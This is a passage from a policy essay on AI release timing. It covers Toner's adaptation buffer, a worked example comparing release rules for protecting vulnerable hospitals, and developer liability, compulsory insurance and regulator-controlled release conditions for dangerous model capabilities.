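Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Companies can keep the newest models private for longer, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities, so that work on defences starts sooner. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological tasks help researchers make those predictions. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

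The second method, starting earlier, is less likely to cause an offset. It gives defenders more time without asking a company to hold back a product, so it doesn't set a date on which the company can claim to have done its part.

A delay could become permission to release if people treat its end as proof of safety, so the terms of the delay matter. In the hospital example from the previous section, engineers could fix 100 of 1,000 vulnerable hospitals a month. The company could wait for a fixed time, until a certain share of hospitals were safe, or until both conditions were met.

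| Release rule | Hospitals fixed at 100 a month | Hospitals fixed at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 400 still vulnerable | None vulnerable |
| When 95% are fixed | After 9.5 months, 50 vulnerable | After 4.75 months, 50 vulnerable |
| After 6 months or when 95% are fixed, whichever is later | After 9.5 months, 50 vulnerable | After 6 months, none vulnerable |

If the release date is fixed, faster repairs make hospitals safer, but slow repairs leave many of them exposed. If the company can instead release its model once a target for repairs is met, faster repairs lead to an earlier release, with just as many hospitals vulnerable on release day. An earlier release may be worthwhile if the model is useful. The target gives the company a reason to help with the repairs, but also to exaggerate how many hospitals are safe.

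Requiring both conditions works best in this example, but only if other developers also wait. One company's delay stops protecting the hospitals when a competitor releases a similar model. In Gan's model, too, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, because its competitors slow down only partly.

If the capability will spread eventually, as Toner expects, the technology determines how much time there is to prepare, and the company chooses only whether to use that time well. This is fair when a competitor is about to reproduce the capability. It is a poor excuse for a company with a long lead, because that company can still extend the buffer.

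### Liability, insurance and release conditions

The obvious remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm. In the three-model example, a fully liable developer makes the best choice both before and after the defences arrive. The offset remains under liability, but the developer takes only the extra risks that are worth taking.

Partial liability is less reliable. Without defences, raising the developer's share from 1% to 20% reduces harm from $200 million to $70 million. With defences in place, the same increase makes no difference, because the developer releases the strongest model either way. A government about to spend heavily on defences may therefore need stricter liability to keep their full benefit.

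Courts would also struggle to identify who should pay. An attacker might use several models, or a copy that someone else has modified, and victims might not know that AI was involved. Each missed case lowers the share of the damage that the developer expects to pay for. Even a developer found liable could not pay $100 billion in damages if it were worth only $10 billion.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but the premium has to depend on the model. In the example, an insurer that covered all the harm and set premiums equal to its expected payouts would charge $20 million for the modest model, $70 million for the strong one and $200 million for the strongest. The developer would choose the modest model, as it would under full liability. If the insurer instead charged $30 million for any model, the developer would choose the strongest.

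Insurers can set such prices for common losses like fraud once they have enough claims to learn from. There are no past claims for a pandemic caused with the help of AI, and one such event could bankrupt the insurer too. If the government promised to cover losses above some limit, it would bring back the liability cap for the worst disasters.

For those disasters, rules on release have the advantage of applying before anyone is hurt. They should not loosen automatically when someone reports a better defence. A regulator could keep the existing safeguards in place until independent testers had shown that the defence works against attackers who try to get around it. The phishing filter in the previous section became much less effective once attackers adjusted, and a company that had published its model because of the filter's early results would have been unable to take it back.

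The regulator would still need a way to relax the rule. If new defences cut the expected harm from the strongest model to $10 million, a permanent ban would give up a $90 million gain to avoid that harm. Reviewing such cases takes skill and independence, and companies will know more about their models than the regulator does. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate and the rules covered all the leading developers.
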